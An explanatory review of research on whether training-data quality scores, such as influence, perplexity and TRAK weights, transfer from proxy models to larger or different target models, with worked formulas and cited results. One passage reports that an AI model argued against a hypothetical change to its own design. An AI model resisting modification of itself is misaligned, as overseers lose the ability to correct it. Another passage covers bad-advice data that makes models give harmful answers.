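# Do training-data quality scores transfer across models and objectives?

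## What a data quality score measures and what it means for it to transfer

A data quality score is a number that estimates how useful a training example, or a whole dataset, will be for training a model. Language model developers have far more text than they want to use, and much of it is poor, so they score every example and keep the highest-scoring ones. One model (the scoring model) assigns the scores, and another (the target model) trains on the examples that are kept. Scoring takes computing time, so developers like to use a proxy model, a small model that stands in for a large target. They also reuse scores from a different model family, meaning another developer's line of models with its own architecture, training data and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens, the units a model reads). A score transfers if it is still a good guide when the target model differs from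 the scoring model in size or family. Most direct tests have used models with up to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so applying their results to the largest commercial systems is extrapolation.

Whether quality scores transfer becomes a practical question whenever a team scores a dataset once and publishes the filtered version. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running such a large model over their whole collection of 15 trillion tokens would have cost too much, so they fitted a small classifier to the ratings, ran it over everything, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. The resulting public dataset, FineWeb-Edu, holds 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

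Other teams have built on FineWeb-Edu. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a suite of English-French models, trained four test models of 1.5 billion parameters on four candidate datasets, found FineWeb-Edu among the best two, and adopted it. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) used a scoring model built on Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 322 million rows of a FineWeb-Edu variant and kept 16% of them. Both projects started from pages selected by a classifier trained on Llama-3-70B's ratings. Penedo and colleagues had checked the benefit of this selection on target models of 1.71 billion parameters, where accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. That result does not establish whether the same pages are right for a model of another size, family or purpose.

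### The stages at which developers select data

In pretraining, a model trains on trillions of tokens, mostly web text, adjusting its parameters to predict each next token. It gains its general command of language and facts at this stage. Developers use quality scores to choose which pages or sources to include in the training data.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on prompts paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer a prompt rather than just continue the text. The datasets are much smaller than in pretraining, from a thousand examples to a few million, and the effects of poorly chosen examples appear quickly.

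Preference training uses preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on these pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO measures this change against a frozen copy of the starting model, which limits how far the trained model drifts from it.

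Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a second model, the reward model, which first learns from preference judgements to give any response a single score. The policy, the language model being trained, then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring responses more likely. A DPO dataset is complete before training begins, but in RLHF the policy keeps producing new text, so the reward model has to score responses that did not exist when its developers tested it.

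### The kinds of score

Influence is the estimated change in a model's loss on some test case from adding or removing a training example. (Loss measures how badly the model predicts the right answer.) The direct way to find it is to train twice, once with the example and once without. Nobody can afford that for millions of examples, so researchers estimate the change from a single trained model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the standard formula, which for a test loss L reads:

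I(z) = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The term ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on training example z. It has one number per parameter and points in the direction that raises the loss on z fastest. Training on z pushes the parameters the opposite way. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the push in directions where the rest of the data constrain the parameters tightly and enlarges it where they constrain them loosely. The term ∇L(test) is the gradient of the test loss, and ᵀ transposes it so that the product is a single number, the effect of the push on the test loss. The minus sign is there because training moves against the gradient.

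If a model has a single parameter, a curvature of 2, and gradients of 0.4 on the training example and 0.5 on the test case, the example's influence is −(0.5 × 0.4) / 2 = −0.1. The negative sign means that giving the example more weight lowers the test loss. Selection methods usually flip the sign so that higher scores mean more helpful examples. With a curvature of 20, the influence would be a tenth as large.

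For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical version simplifies or omits it. EK-FAC uses a simplified Hessian. LESS, a common method for picking fine-tuning data, omits the Hessian and measures only how closely the training and test gradients align at several points during a short warm-up run. Paulo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with plain gradient similarity and found EK-FAC slightly better at filtering. All these scores depend on one particular set of parameters.

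Loss can also be used directly as a score. A model's loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives each token, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 4 means the model did about as well as if it had picked among four equally likely tokens each time. High perplexity can mark either an instructive example or a garbled one, so researchers have tried selecting examples with the highest perplexity and examples from the middle of the range. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both. It also tested the loss on an answer given its question divided by the loss on the answer alone, and scores based on how closely the model's internal representation of an example resembles that of a few sample tasks.

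Stability scores track when in training a model first gets an example right and whether it stays right afterwards. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) adapted two such measures to language models in *Rethinking Data Selection*. Confidence is the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer, averaged over passes through the data. Variability is the standard deviation of that probability across those passes. An example that the model learns early and keeps getting right has high confidence and low variability, and most methods treat it as easy and drop it first.

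A reward model scores individual responses. A preference pair is usually scored by its margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Reward models learn from differences within pairs, so adding a constant to every score leaves the margins unchanged, and raw scores from two reward models are not on a common scale. In RLHF, both the order of the scores and their spread over a policy's own responses, called the reward variance, matter.

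Ratings such as FineWeb-Edu's come from a language model that grades text, and often a classifier is then trained to predict those grades with less compute. Penedo and colleagues report that their classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed pages and wrongly accepted ones) of 82% at the cut-off of 3. That test treated Llama 3's grades as the truth, so it measures how closely the classifier matches Llama 3, and repeating a mistake that Llama 3 makes consistently counts as a correct answer. A blind spot is a kind of example that a scoring model systematically misjudges, so the resulting errors don't cancel out over a large dataset as random errors tend to.

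Data Shapley scores each training example by the average gain in performance from adding it to subsets of the other examples, with every subset size weighted equally. Performance is usually measured as accuracy on held-out examples, though that choice is debatable. Calculating the scores exactly requires a training run for every possible subset, so researchers estimate them by sampling or work only on small problems.

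*KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025) sorts valuation methods by what they depend on. Influence scores depend on one fitted model and can flip when that model or its settings change. Data Shapley depends on the learning algorithm. The paper's own method values each training example by its effect on the distance between the training data and a trusted clean sample, without using a target model. Every target model therefore gets the same scores, but this doesn't show that the scores suit any of them.

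### Four claims under one word

"Transfer" can mean any of four things:

1. The scores agree: two scoring models give an example about the same number.
2. The rankings agree: they put the examples in about the same order.
3. The selected subsets agree: they pick mostly the same examples.
4. The selected data help: the target model performs better after training on them. This is downstream utility, the thing developers want.

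When the cut-off is fixed, it matters whether two models give pages the same scores. If a second model rated every page exactly one point below Llama 3, the two would rank the pages identically, but a cut-off of 3 would keep far fewer pages using the second model's scores.

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Spearman's coefficient, the usual version, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose models A and B rank ten items as follows.

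| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank from A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank from B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The squared differences are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which sum to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/990, or about 0.88. A developer who keeps the top three gets items 1, 2 and 3 from A and items 1, 5 and 4 from B, so the two selections share only one item despite a correlation that most readers would call strong. If B had reversed items 7 to 10 instead, the correlation would still be 0.88, but the two selections would be identical. This is because the coefficient gives a displacement the same weight anywhere in the ranking, while selection depends only on whether an item ranks above or below the cutoff.

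Selection overlap is the share of one model's picks that the other also picks, and it means little without the share expected by chance. Two unrelated selections that each keep a fraction p of the pool overlap by p on average. In the example, each model keeps 30%, so chance alone gives 0.9 shared items out of three, and the observed overlap of one item is about what chance would give. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), changing the target task of a filter that kept 20% of FineWeb-Edu replaced 55% of the chosen documents. The remaining 45% overlap is well above the 20% expected by chance, but too low for a developer to consider the two selections the same dataset. Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared examples by the number of distinct examples across both sets. Two equal-sized selections that share half their members have an overlap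 of 0.5 and a Jaccard index of 0.33, so figures from papers that use different measures need converting before they can be compared.

In real data, two sets of scores can be highly correlated and still select partly different examples, even when they are separated by only a little more training. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, scored 10,000 examples with gradients saved at one checkpoint and again with gradients from 40 training steps later, on Qwen3-4B and on Llama-3.2-1B. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.952 to 0.991, but membership of the top tenth changed by 10 to 22%.

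This kind of agreement does not guarantee that the data help. Su and colleagues found that training on the highest-scoring examples can do worse than training on random ones, even when the scoring model and the target model are the same. Their pool held 5,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and 5,000 general instructions from the Dolly dataset, and the aim was to do well on GSM8K. They scored the pool with Qwen3-4B, then trained the same model on the 1,000 examples with the highest influence. It solved 26.3% of the test problems, compared with 38.9% after training on 1,000 random examples. The top 1,000 were all mathematics problems within a narrow band of lengths. When the researchers used the same scores but set quotas by source and prompt length, accuracy rose to 55.3%.

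A quality score values each example separately, but training uses examples together. Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, write the value of a subset as the sum of its examples' separate values plus a term for every pair. The pair term is positive when two examples are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and negative when they overlap. For example, if two near-copies are worth 1 each but only 1.1 together, their pair term is −0.9. In the paper's instruction data, examples from different domains tended to complement one another, while examples within a domain were often redundant. Ranking examples by their individual scores leaves out the pair terms, so it can yield a bad subset even when every score is correct.

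Two selections can also overlap little and still produce similar models. Two random tenths of a large, fairly uniform pool share only about a tenth of their members, yet the models trained on them usually turn out much alike. Low overlap therefore does not prove that a score has failed to transfer, because the pool may hold many equally good choices.

Measuring downstream utility requires a separate experiment in which the target model is trained on the selected data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) first measured whether the losses of small and large models rise and fall together across ten training datasets. It then used small models to select data for a 760-million-parameter target and compared the results with random selection. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82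 between the rankings of selected subsets at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Both this correlation and the loss correlation are calculated over whole datasets rather than individual examples, so a high value does not imply that models agree about single examples.

Transferring a ranking is also different from transferring a method. Pandia and colleagues found that picking examples by variability was among the best options on one question-answering dataset for both Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. This is evidence that the method works on two model families, but it does not show that the examples picked for Llama would also have worked for OLMo.

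### Random selection and reruns as baselines

Any claim of transfer needs a comparison with random selection, which requires no scoring and is hard to beat. Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 to train Llama 2 7B and averaged the results over seven tasks. Random selection scored 40.9. Choosing the highest-perplexity examples scored 34.2 and the question-and-answer loss ratio 38.7, while LESS scored 44.2 and the best method, based on internal representations, 46.4. With a pool of 5.8 million, choosing the highest-perplexity examples scored only 30.4. Several of the methods therefore did worse than random selection even without transferring their scores to another model.

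To find the reason, Pandia and colleagues grouped training examples into clusters and measured how far each selection's mix of clusters differed from that of the full data. Random selection differed least in every setting, and accuracy fell as the difference grew, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Difficult examples are concentrated in a few regions of the data, whereas a random sample covers all the regions. These correlations cannot prove that coverage is the cause. But a selection method that the researchers built for coverage alone performed about as well as random selection on single-topic datasets and better on a varied mixture, as their explanation predicts.

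The random baseline also has to suit the comparison. Ivison and colleagues tested two, one that sampled sources in proportion to their share of the pool and one that sampled them equally. In the smaller pool, equal sampling did better, at 42.2. A transferred score that beats only the weaker baseline may only have balanced the sources.

The second baseline is how closely a model's data scores agree when it is trained more than once. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same dataset can yield different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier twice, swapping the order of just two images of the same class. The same image received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when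 it came later. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) repeated the valuation of 20 images five times with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out scores and 0.038 for Data Shapley. If rankings from the same model don't agree across runs, a mismatch with another model's ranking can't be attributed to the difference between the models.

Language-model scores are often steadier than that. Paulo and colleagues trained models on examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then scored each example by how much it contributed to the harm. Rankings from two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models, drawn from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6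 on the car advice, and some pairs correlated negatively on the other two sets. Because even seeds of the same model don't agree perfectly, the midpoint of the car-advice range, 0.45, should be compared with the midpoint for seeds, about 0.80, rather than with 1. Dividing 0.45 by 0.80, a standard correction for noisy measurements, puts the underlying agreement at roughly 0.56, so the models do disagree, but less than the raw figure suggests.

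Paulo and colleagues also retrained twelve times with each filter. Removing a random fifth of the career advice left OLMo 3 7B at its original rate of about 45% harmful answers. Removing the fifth that OLMo's own scores ranked most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Filtering with other models' scores generally moved the rate in the same directions but by less, so part of the benefit carried over even with a modest rank correlation.

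Reproducibility also varies by method. In *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, rankings from influence functions had a stability of 0.85 across seeds and checkpoints, compared with 0.70 for rankings based on similar internal representations. Two stable methods can still disagree because they measure different things. Averaging over more runs does not always show which example is worse, either. Panda and colleagues imagine one bad example whose removal raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, and another whose removal raises it by a full point in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Removing the first is better for a developer who trains once, while removing the second is better for one who trains many times and keeps the best model.

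Chance affects the target model's training too. According to *MAGIC* (2025), the part of a prediction error that comes from this randomness cannot be traced to the data. Su and colleagues retrained on identical selections and found that GSM8K accuracy varied by up to 8.9 points, with a standard deviation of 4.25. If two selections were compared using one run each, the difference between them would then have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a transferred score's 5-point win in a single comparison may be due to chance.

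## Influence and loss scores from small models applied to larger ones

Scoring a dataset by influence can take far more computation than training the model that does the scoring. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that a 760-million-parameter model needs about 38 times as much computation to score a pool of 80 million text samples as to train. Scoring requires a gradient for every sample in the pool, including the roughly 90% the model will never train on. A proxy model with a sixth of the parameters cuts the total computation to about a sixth. This saving is of little use if the larger model would benefit from different data, a possibility researchers have been testing since at least 2023.

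### Early tests with influence, perplexity and difficulty

An early comparison gave reason to doubt that influence scores transfer between model sizes. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the training texts that most influenced particular responses from models of 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one response, an AI assistant explained why a hypothetical change to its design would be a bad idea. The most influential texts for the smaller model typically shared only superficial wording with that exchange. Those for the larger model were about the same subject, and the top one discussed how to design the objectives of an advanced AI agent. If this pattern is general, texts rank highly for a small model because of similar wording and for a large model because of related ideas. The comparison did not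 test how well the 52-billion-parameter model would have done if trained on the smaller model's choices.

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, trained models on data selected by perplexity pruning, which keeps only texts within a chosen range of perplexity. They scored the texts with models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters. The best result came from the 52-billion-parameter model, which was far larger than any model they trained on the pruned data. Keeping the middle half of its ranking improved perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% over no pruning. This result is of little help to a developer who wants to score data with a small model and train a larger one.

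In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model on one part of a dataset, used it to score the rest by perplexity, and kept half to train larger models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They averaged accuracy over 33 question-answering tasks, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero, and compared the results with training on unpruned data. On the Pile, a collection of 22 varied sources, keeping the high-perplexity half raised the average by 1.89 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 2.04 for the 3-billion one. On Dolma, which is mostly web pages, keeping the middle half by perplexity raised it by 1.51 and 0.59 points, respectively. The unpruned data exceeded the training budget, so the baseline amounts to random selection, which makes the comparison fair.

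The two studies also measured success differently. Marion and colleagues mainly used perplexity. In Ankner and colleagues' study, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pruned Pile had worse perplexity on held-out Pile text (8.51, up from 7.83) but higher accuracy on the tasks. Perplexity alone would have suggested that the small scoring model had done harm.

The best range of perplexities differed between the two datasets, and the researchers warn that the best technique for one mix of sources may hurt results on another. A developer therefore has to find the right range for each dataset by experiment. Training the 1-billion-parameter model for five times as long left the gain on the Pile almost unchanged at 1.74 points but cut the gain on Dolma to 0.84. Scores on symbolic problem solving fell in every comparison, including from 4.88 to 2.91 for the 3-billion-parameter model on the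 Pile. The main experiments did not include a larger scoring model, so they show that a small model's scores are useful but not how much a larger model's scores would have added.

Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, did make that comparison, for fine-tuning. Their score, the learning percentage, is the share of an example's total drop in perplexity that happens in the first pass through the data:

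LP = (P₀ − P₁) / (P₀ − Pₙ)

Here P₀ is the perplexity before training, P₁ the perplexity after one pass and Pₙ the perplexity at the end. An example whose perplexity falls from 20 to 12 in the first pass and finishes at 10 has a learning percentage of 0.8. One that falls from 20 to 17 and finishes at 10 scores 0.3, so it counts as harder. The researchers clustered the data by meaning and kept the hardest examples in each cluster.

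Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written instructions, the rankings from the 350-million- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OPT, Meta's family of open models, had a tau of 0.52. They therefore agreed on the order of about 76% of pairs. Tau rose steadily with the size of the smaller model, reaching 0.69 at 6.7 billion parameters. Tau between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models was 0.78.

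The selected examples overlapped less when the researchers kept a smaller share of the data. Some of that drop would occur even if the selections were unrelated, because their expected Jaccard index is about 0.20 when each keeps a third of the data and only about 0.05 when each keeps a tenth. Mekala and colleagues recommend a proxy of at least 2.7 billion parameters for small selections.

Even so, the smallest proxy's scores selected usable data. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, OPT 13B trained on the tenth of Alpaca selected with the 350-million-parameter model won more than half of its comparisons with OPT 13B trained on the full dataset. Across the selection sizes, using the small model's scores instead of the large model's own lowered the win rate by 1.4 points. The test had 805 prompts, which gives a single win rate near 50% a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the drop could be due to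 chance. Some of the success may also come from selecting within clusters, which guarantees broad coverage whichever model does the scoring.

Later work suggests that results on small pools may not hold for larger ones. Ivison and colleagues point out that researchers usually test selection methods by taking about 10,000 examples from pools of 100,000 to 200,000, whereas developers of widely used models select hundreds of thousands or millions. In their own tests, they selected up to 2.5 million examples, and some methods did worse as the pool grew. A small model's difficulty ranking worked on Alpaca, but Alpaca is smaller than even the usual test pool, so that result is weak evidence about a pool of millions.

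### Ten training sets at different model sizes

Khaddaj and colleagues examined the effect of scale more systematically. Six of their ten training datasets were natural sources: a broad web mixture, arXiv papers, books, Wikipedia, academic articles from Semantic Scholar, and Markdown files from code repositories. The other four were subsets of C4, a large collection of web text. Three were chosen by published selection methods, and the fourth contained the examples that one of those methods rated most harmful.

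On each dataset, the researchers trained a target model with 760 million parameters and proxy models with as few as about 40 million. They trained every model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so the models differ much more in computation than in parameters. They measured each model's loss on six test sets: C4, the Pile, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation), and the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA. For each test set, they checked whether the datasets that gave the proxy a low loss also gave the target a low loss.

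The losses of a 57-million-parameter proxy correlated highly with the target model's, although the proxy trained with 175 times less computation. (An appendix instead gives the proxy's size as 80 million parameters and the difference in computation as 85 times.) With the smallest proxy, which used 370 times less computation than the target, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but weakened on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

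Each of these correlations uses ten points, one for each of ten very different datasets. Models trained on Markdown files and on Wikipedia will have quite different losses on TriviaQA at almost any size, and such wide differences make a high correlation easier to get. A developer is more likely to choose between two filtered versions of the same web crawl, which is a harder test. Rankings of datasets can also depend on the learning rate of the small runs.

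A proxy's loss can be informative even on a task the proxy can't do. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, small proxies did no better than guessing, yet their losses closely followed the target's. Accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes the wrong ones, but loss responds to smaller shifts in probability. Suppose a proxy gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 after training on one dataset and 0.24 after training on another, while a wrong answer has 0.40 in both cases. Accuracy is zero both times, but the second dataset gives the lower loss. Developers using a proxy on a hard task should therefore compare losses.

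Khaddaj and colleagues also compared proxy and target losses on individual test questions. The losses correlated highly on the great majority of HellaSwag questions but less strongly on SQuAD. Even for a single question, the correlation measures how similarly whole training datasets affect the two models, not whether one training example is equally valuable to both.

### Datamodels, TRAK and the linear datamodeling score

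To study single training examples, Khaddaj and colleagues used datamodels. A datamodel predicts a model's loss on one test example from the list of training examples that the model saw. The direct way to build one has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a new model on each subset.
3. Record each model's loss on the test example.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from which training examples were in the subset.

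The regression gives every training example a weight, and the predicted loss for a subset D is the sum of its members' weights:

predicted loss(D) = Σ τᵢ, summed over the examples i in D

A training example with a negative weight lowers the loss on the test example. The weights are data quality scores for that one test example, and averaging them over many test examples gives scores for a task. The prediction is a plain sum, so it doesn't include interactions between pairs of training examples.

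Building datamodels this way requires far too many training runs for a language model. TRAK is a cheaper way to estimate the weights. It starts from a model that has already finished training and treats its output as a linear function of its parameters, which is a fair approximation for small changes. Each example then reduces to its gradient, and the problem becomes a logistic regression with gradients as the inputs. Statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. The gradients have as many entries as the model has parameters, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix that shortens each one (to 15,360 numbers in the language experiments) while roughly preserving how similar they are. In the version that Khaddaj and colleagues used, the scores are:

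τ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ

Here φ(z) is the shortened gradient for test example z, and Φ is a table with one shortened gradient per training example. The middle term replaces the inverse Hessian in the influence formula. To even out differences between training runs, the researchers averaged over eight models of each size for images and three for text.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well such weights predict the loss of a trained model. Researchers draw new random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record its loss on a test example. They predict this loss by adding up the weights of the subset's members. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, averaged over test examples.

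Suppose four training examples A, B, C and D have weights −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Subset | Predicted loss (sum of weights) | Actual loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| A, C | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| B, D | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| C, D | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The predictions put the last two subsets in the right order and swap the first two, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The LDS depends only on the order of the losses, so the predicted and actual losses can be on different scales. To test a proxy, researchers take the weights from the small model and the actual losses from target-sized models.

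Khaddaj and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers of the same basic design but different widths. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, the target had about 181 million parameters. Weights computed from the target itself reached an LDS of 0.21, and weights from proxies up to about 1,000 times smaller still reached 0.19. On the smaller CIFAR-10 set, the LDS fell sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller than the target.

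An LDS of 0.21 is low even though it comes from the target's own weights. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute this to crude current methods for estimating datamodels and to randomness in training, which no set of weights can predict. They say future methods might show a different trade-off between size and quality.

The low ceiling makes the small drop hard to interpret. Two sets of predictions that each correlate at about 0.2 with the real losses can have almost any correlation with each other, from strongly negative to perfect. Similar LDS values therefore show that proxy and target weights predict losses about equally well, but not that the two models rank the same images highly. To compare the rankings, the researchers looked at the images with the highest and lowest weights and found a large overlap between model sizes.

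### Selecting text with a proxy's scores

The test closest to what developers do used DsDm, a selection method from Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024). DsDm chooses the subset of training data predicted to give the lowest loss on a target task. With a linear datamodel, this only requires averaging each training example's weights over sample questions from the task and keeping the examples with the lowest averages.

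Khaddaj and colleagues scored 80 million text samples with models of 125, 350 and 760 million parameters, once for LAMBADA and once for SQuAD. They then trained a 760-million-parameter target model on each selection, a little under a tenth of the pool, and compared it with one trained on a random selection of the same size. All three scoring models chose data that did much better than random. The benefit held up until the scoring model used about a quarter of the target's training computation, roughly the level of the 350-million-parameter model, and then began to fall. The 125-million-parameter model used about 1/34 of the target's computation. The turning point is approximate because only three sizes were tested.

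A fourfold gap is much narrower than the 175-fold gap across which whole datasets still ranked alike. One likely reason is that the loss on a whole dataset averages over millions of examples, so errors about individual ones largely cancel out, whereas selection keeps only the extreme end of a ranking, where an example with an overestimated value is most likely to get in. Using a smaller proxy also saves less computation than the gap in training computation suggests, because scoring accounts for most of the total. The 350-million-parameter proxy reduces the total to a little under half, and the 125-million-parameter proxy reduces it to about a sixth but loses some of the benefit.

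Khaddaj and colleagues measured the LDS on image classifiers and downstream utility on language models. The finding that weights barely degrade with proxies 1,000 times smaller therefore comes from images, while the selection experiment on text supports a much more cautious conclusion.

### Proxies with a different architecture

Those image experiments changed only the width of the network. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the architecture too in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They considered an outsider, such as a data provider seeking payment, who has the training data but not the commercial model trained on it. The outsider has to guess at a similar model, train it on the same data and compute scores from it. The researchers did this with TRAK for three targets (an image classifier, a music generator and the language model GPT-2) and compared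 the predictions with 50 retrained copies of each target.

The image target was ResNet-9, a small network that classified cats and dogs. Scores from an identical model had an LDS of 0.32. A version with a quarter of the parameters reached 0.28, and one with 1.5% of them reached 0.21. ResNet-18, which has more than twice as many parameters as the target, reached only 0.10. A deepened ResNet-9 of almost the same size as ResNet-18 reached 0.28, so size alone can't explain ResNet-18's low LDS.

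Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy should come from the same architecture family as its target. This advice is sound but hard to apply, since ResNet-18 is also a residual network and still gave a poor result. Even within one design, a larger proxy can do worse. For a six-layer music model, a three-layer proxy gave an LDS of 0.45, nearly equal to the target's own 0.46, while a nine-layer proxy gave 0.29.

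In the GPT-2 experiment, which used text, GPT-2's own scores had an LDS of 0.169. Scores from DistilGPT2, a compressed version with two-thirds of the parameters, had an LDS of 0.165, and those from a GPT-2-style model with 3% of the parameters had 0.104. The smallest proxy's scores were more than a third less predictive than GPT-2's own, compared with a drop of a tenth on ImageNet for a much larger gap in size. The GPT-2 tests were small, with fewer than 5,000 training examples and a target model of 124 million parameters.

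An outsider who can query the target can train the proxy to reproduce its outputs, a method called distillation. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the models' outputs became more alike, but the LDS hardly changed, going from 0.099 to 0.105 for ResNet-18. TRAK computes its scores from gradients, which can differ even between models that give the same answers.

The proxy did not always need to be trained on the data. Scores from GPT-2 before any training on the target dataset had an LDS of 0.182, slightly higher than the 0.161 from the fine-tuned version in the same comparison. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the top 60% of examples worked about equally well with either set of scores, and both selections beat random selection. TRAK gave better-than-chance results even on networks with random parameters. Some of the information in these scores must therefore come from the data and the architecture,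 and that part has a good chance of carrying over between similar models.

### Building the proxy from its target

If gradients are what matter, a developer who has the target model can build a proxy that preserves them. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that this is better than using the next smaller model in the family. Ready-made models come in only a few sizes, nobody knows how closely their learning resembles the target's, and there is no systematic way to make it more similar. The researchers' method, IProX, compresses the target and then corrects the result.

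Most of a language model's parameters sit in tables of numbers called weight matrices. A matrix W with m rows and n columns can be approximated by the product of two smaller ones, A with r columns and B with r rows, which together hold r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 512, that is a quarter as many numbers. The standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the A and B whose product is closest to W. Chen and colleagues tested this on a small synthetic network and found that the loss stayed fairly stable under light compression, while the ranking of training examples by influence deteriorated much faster.

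IProX therefore weights the errors before it compresses. It runs a small sample of data through the target and records which directions in each matrix usually receive large inputs and which directions the loss is most sensitive to. Errors in those directions count for more, so the compression preserves those directions better than others. In a second stage, IProX trains the compressed model to match the target's gradients and keep its outputs close to the target's. Together, the two stages use 1% of the training data.

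Chen and colleagues tested this on four target models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, using data from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 human-written instructions. Each proxy model scored the data by gradient similarity, much as LESS does, and the target then trained on the top 5%. The table gives the target's average score across MMLU (knowledge), BBH (reasoning) and TyDiQA (multilingual question answering), with each proxy's size in brackets.

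| Target | Ready-made proxy | Smallest IProX proxy | Largest IProX proxy | Target's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.35 (1B) | 47.54 (1.3B) | 48.97 (2.5B) | 49.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.12 (1B) | 45.65 (1.6B) | 47.06 (3B) | 45.16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.81 (1.7B) | 64.18 (1.5B) | 65.32 (3.1B) | 64.69 |
| Qwen2 7B | 59.06 (1.5B) | 60.43 (3.3B) | 61.62 (5.8B) | 61.22 |

The smallest IProX proxies beat the ready-made ones by 0.2 to 1.5 points, and the largest by 1.5 to 2.9. Most of the improvement was on TyDiQA, with little change on MMLU. The IProX proxy was smaller than the ready-made one only for Qwen3, where the gain was 0.4 points. In the other three cases it was larger, more than twice as large for Qwen2, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the method from that of size.

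The modest differences are also hard to interpret because the averages come without any measure of variation between runs, and the comparison doesn't include random selection. For three of the four targets, the largest IProX proxy chose better data than the target did for itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that smaller models sometimes identify more generally useful data, but the result could also be noise. Either way, a proxy that perfectly reproduced the target's own ranking wouldn't necessarily pick the best data.

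The experiments that removed parts of the method are more persuasive. When ordinary compression replaced the weighted kind, the smallest Llama proxy's average fell from 47.54 to 44.94, well below the ready-made model's 47.35. A proxy derived from the target can therefore be a worse guide than a separately trained related model if it is compressed without the weighting. Leaving out the second stage also lowered the results, particularly for the most compressed proxies. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that matching outputs alone does little to improve influence scores.

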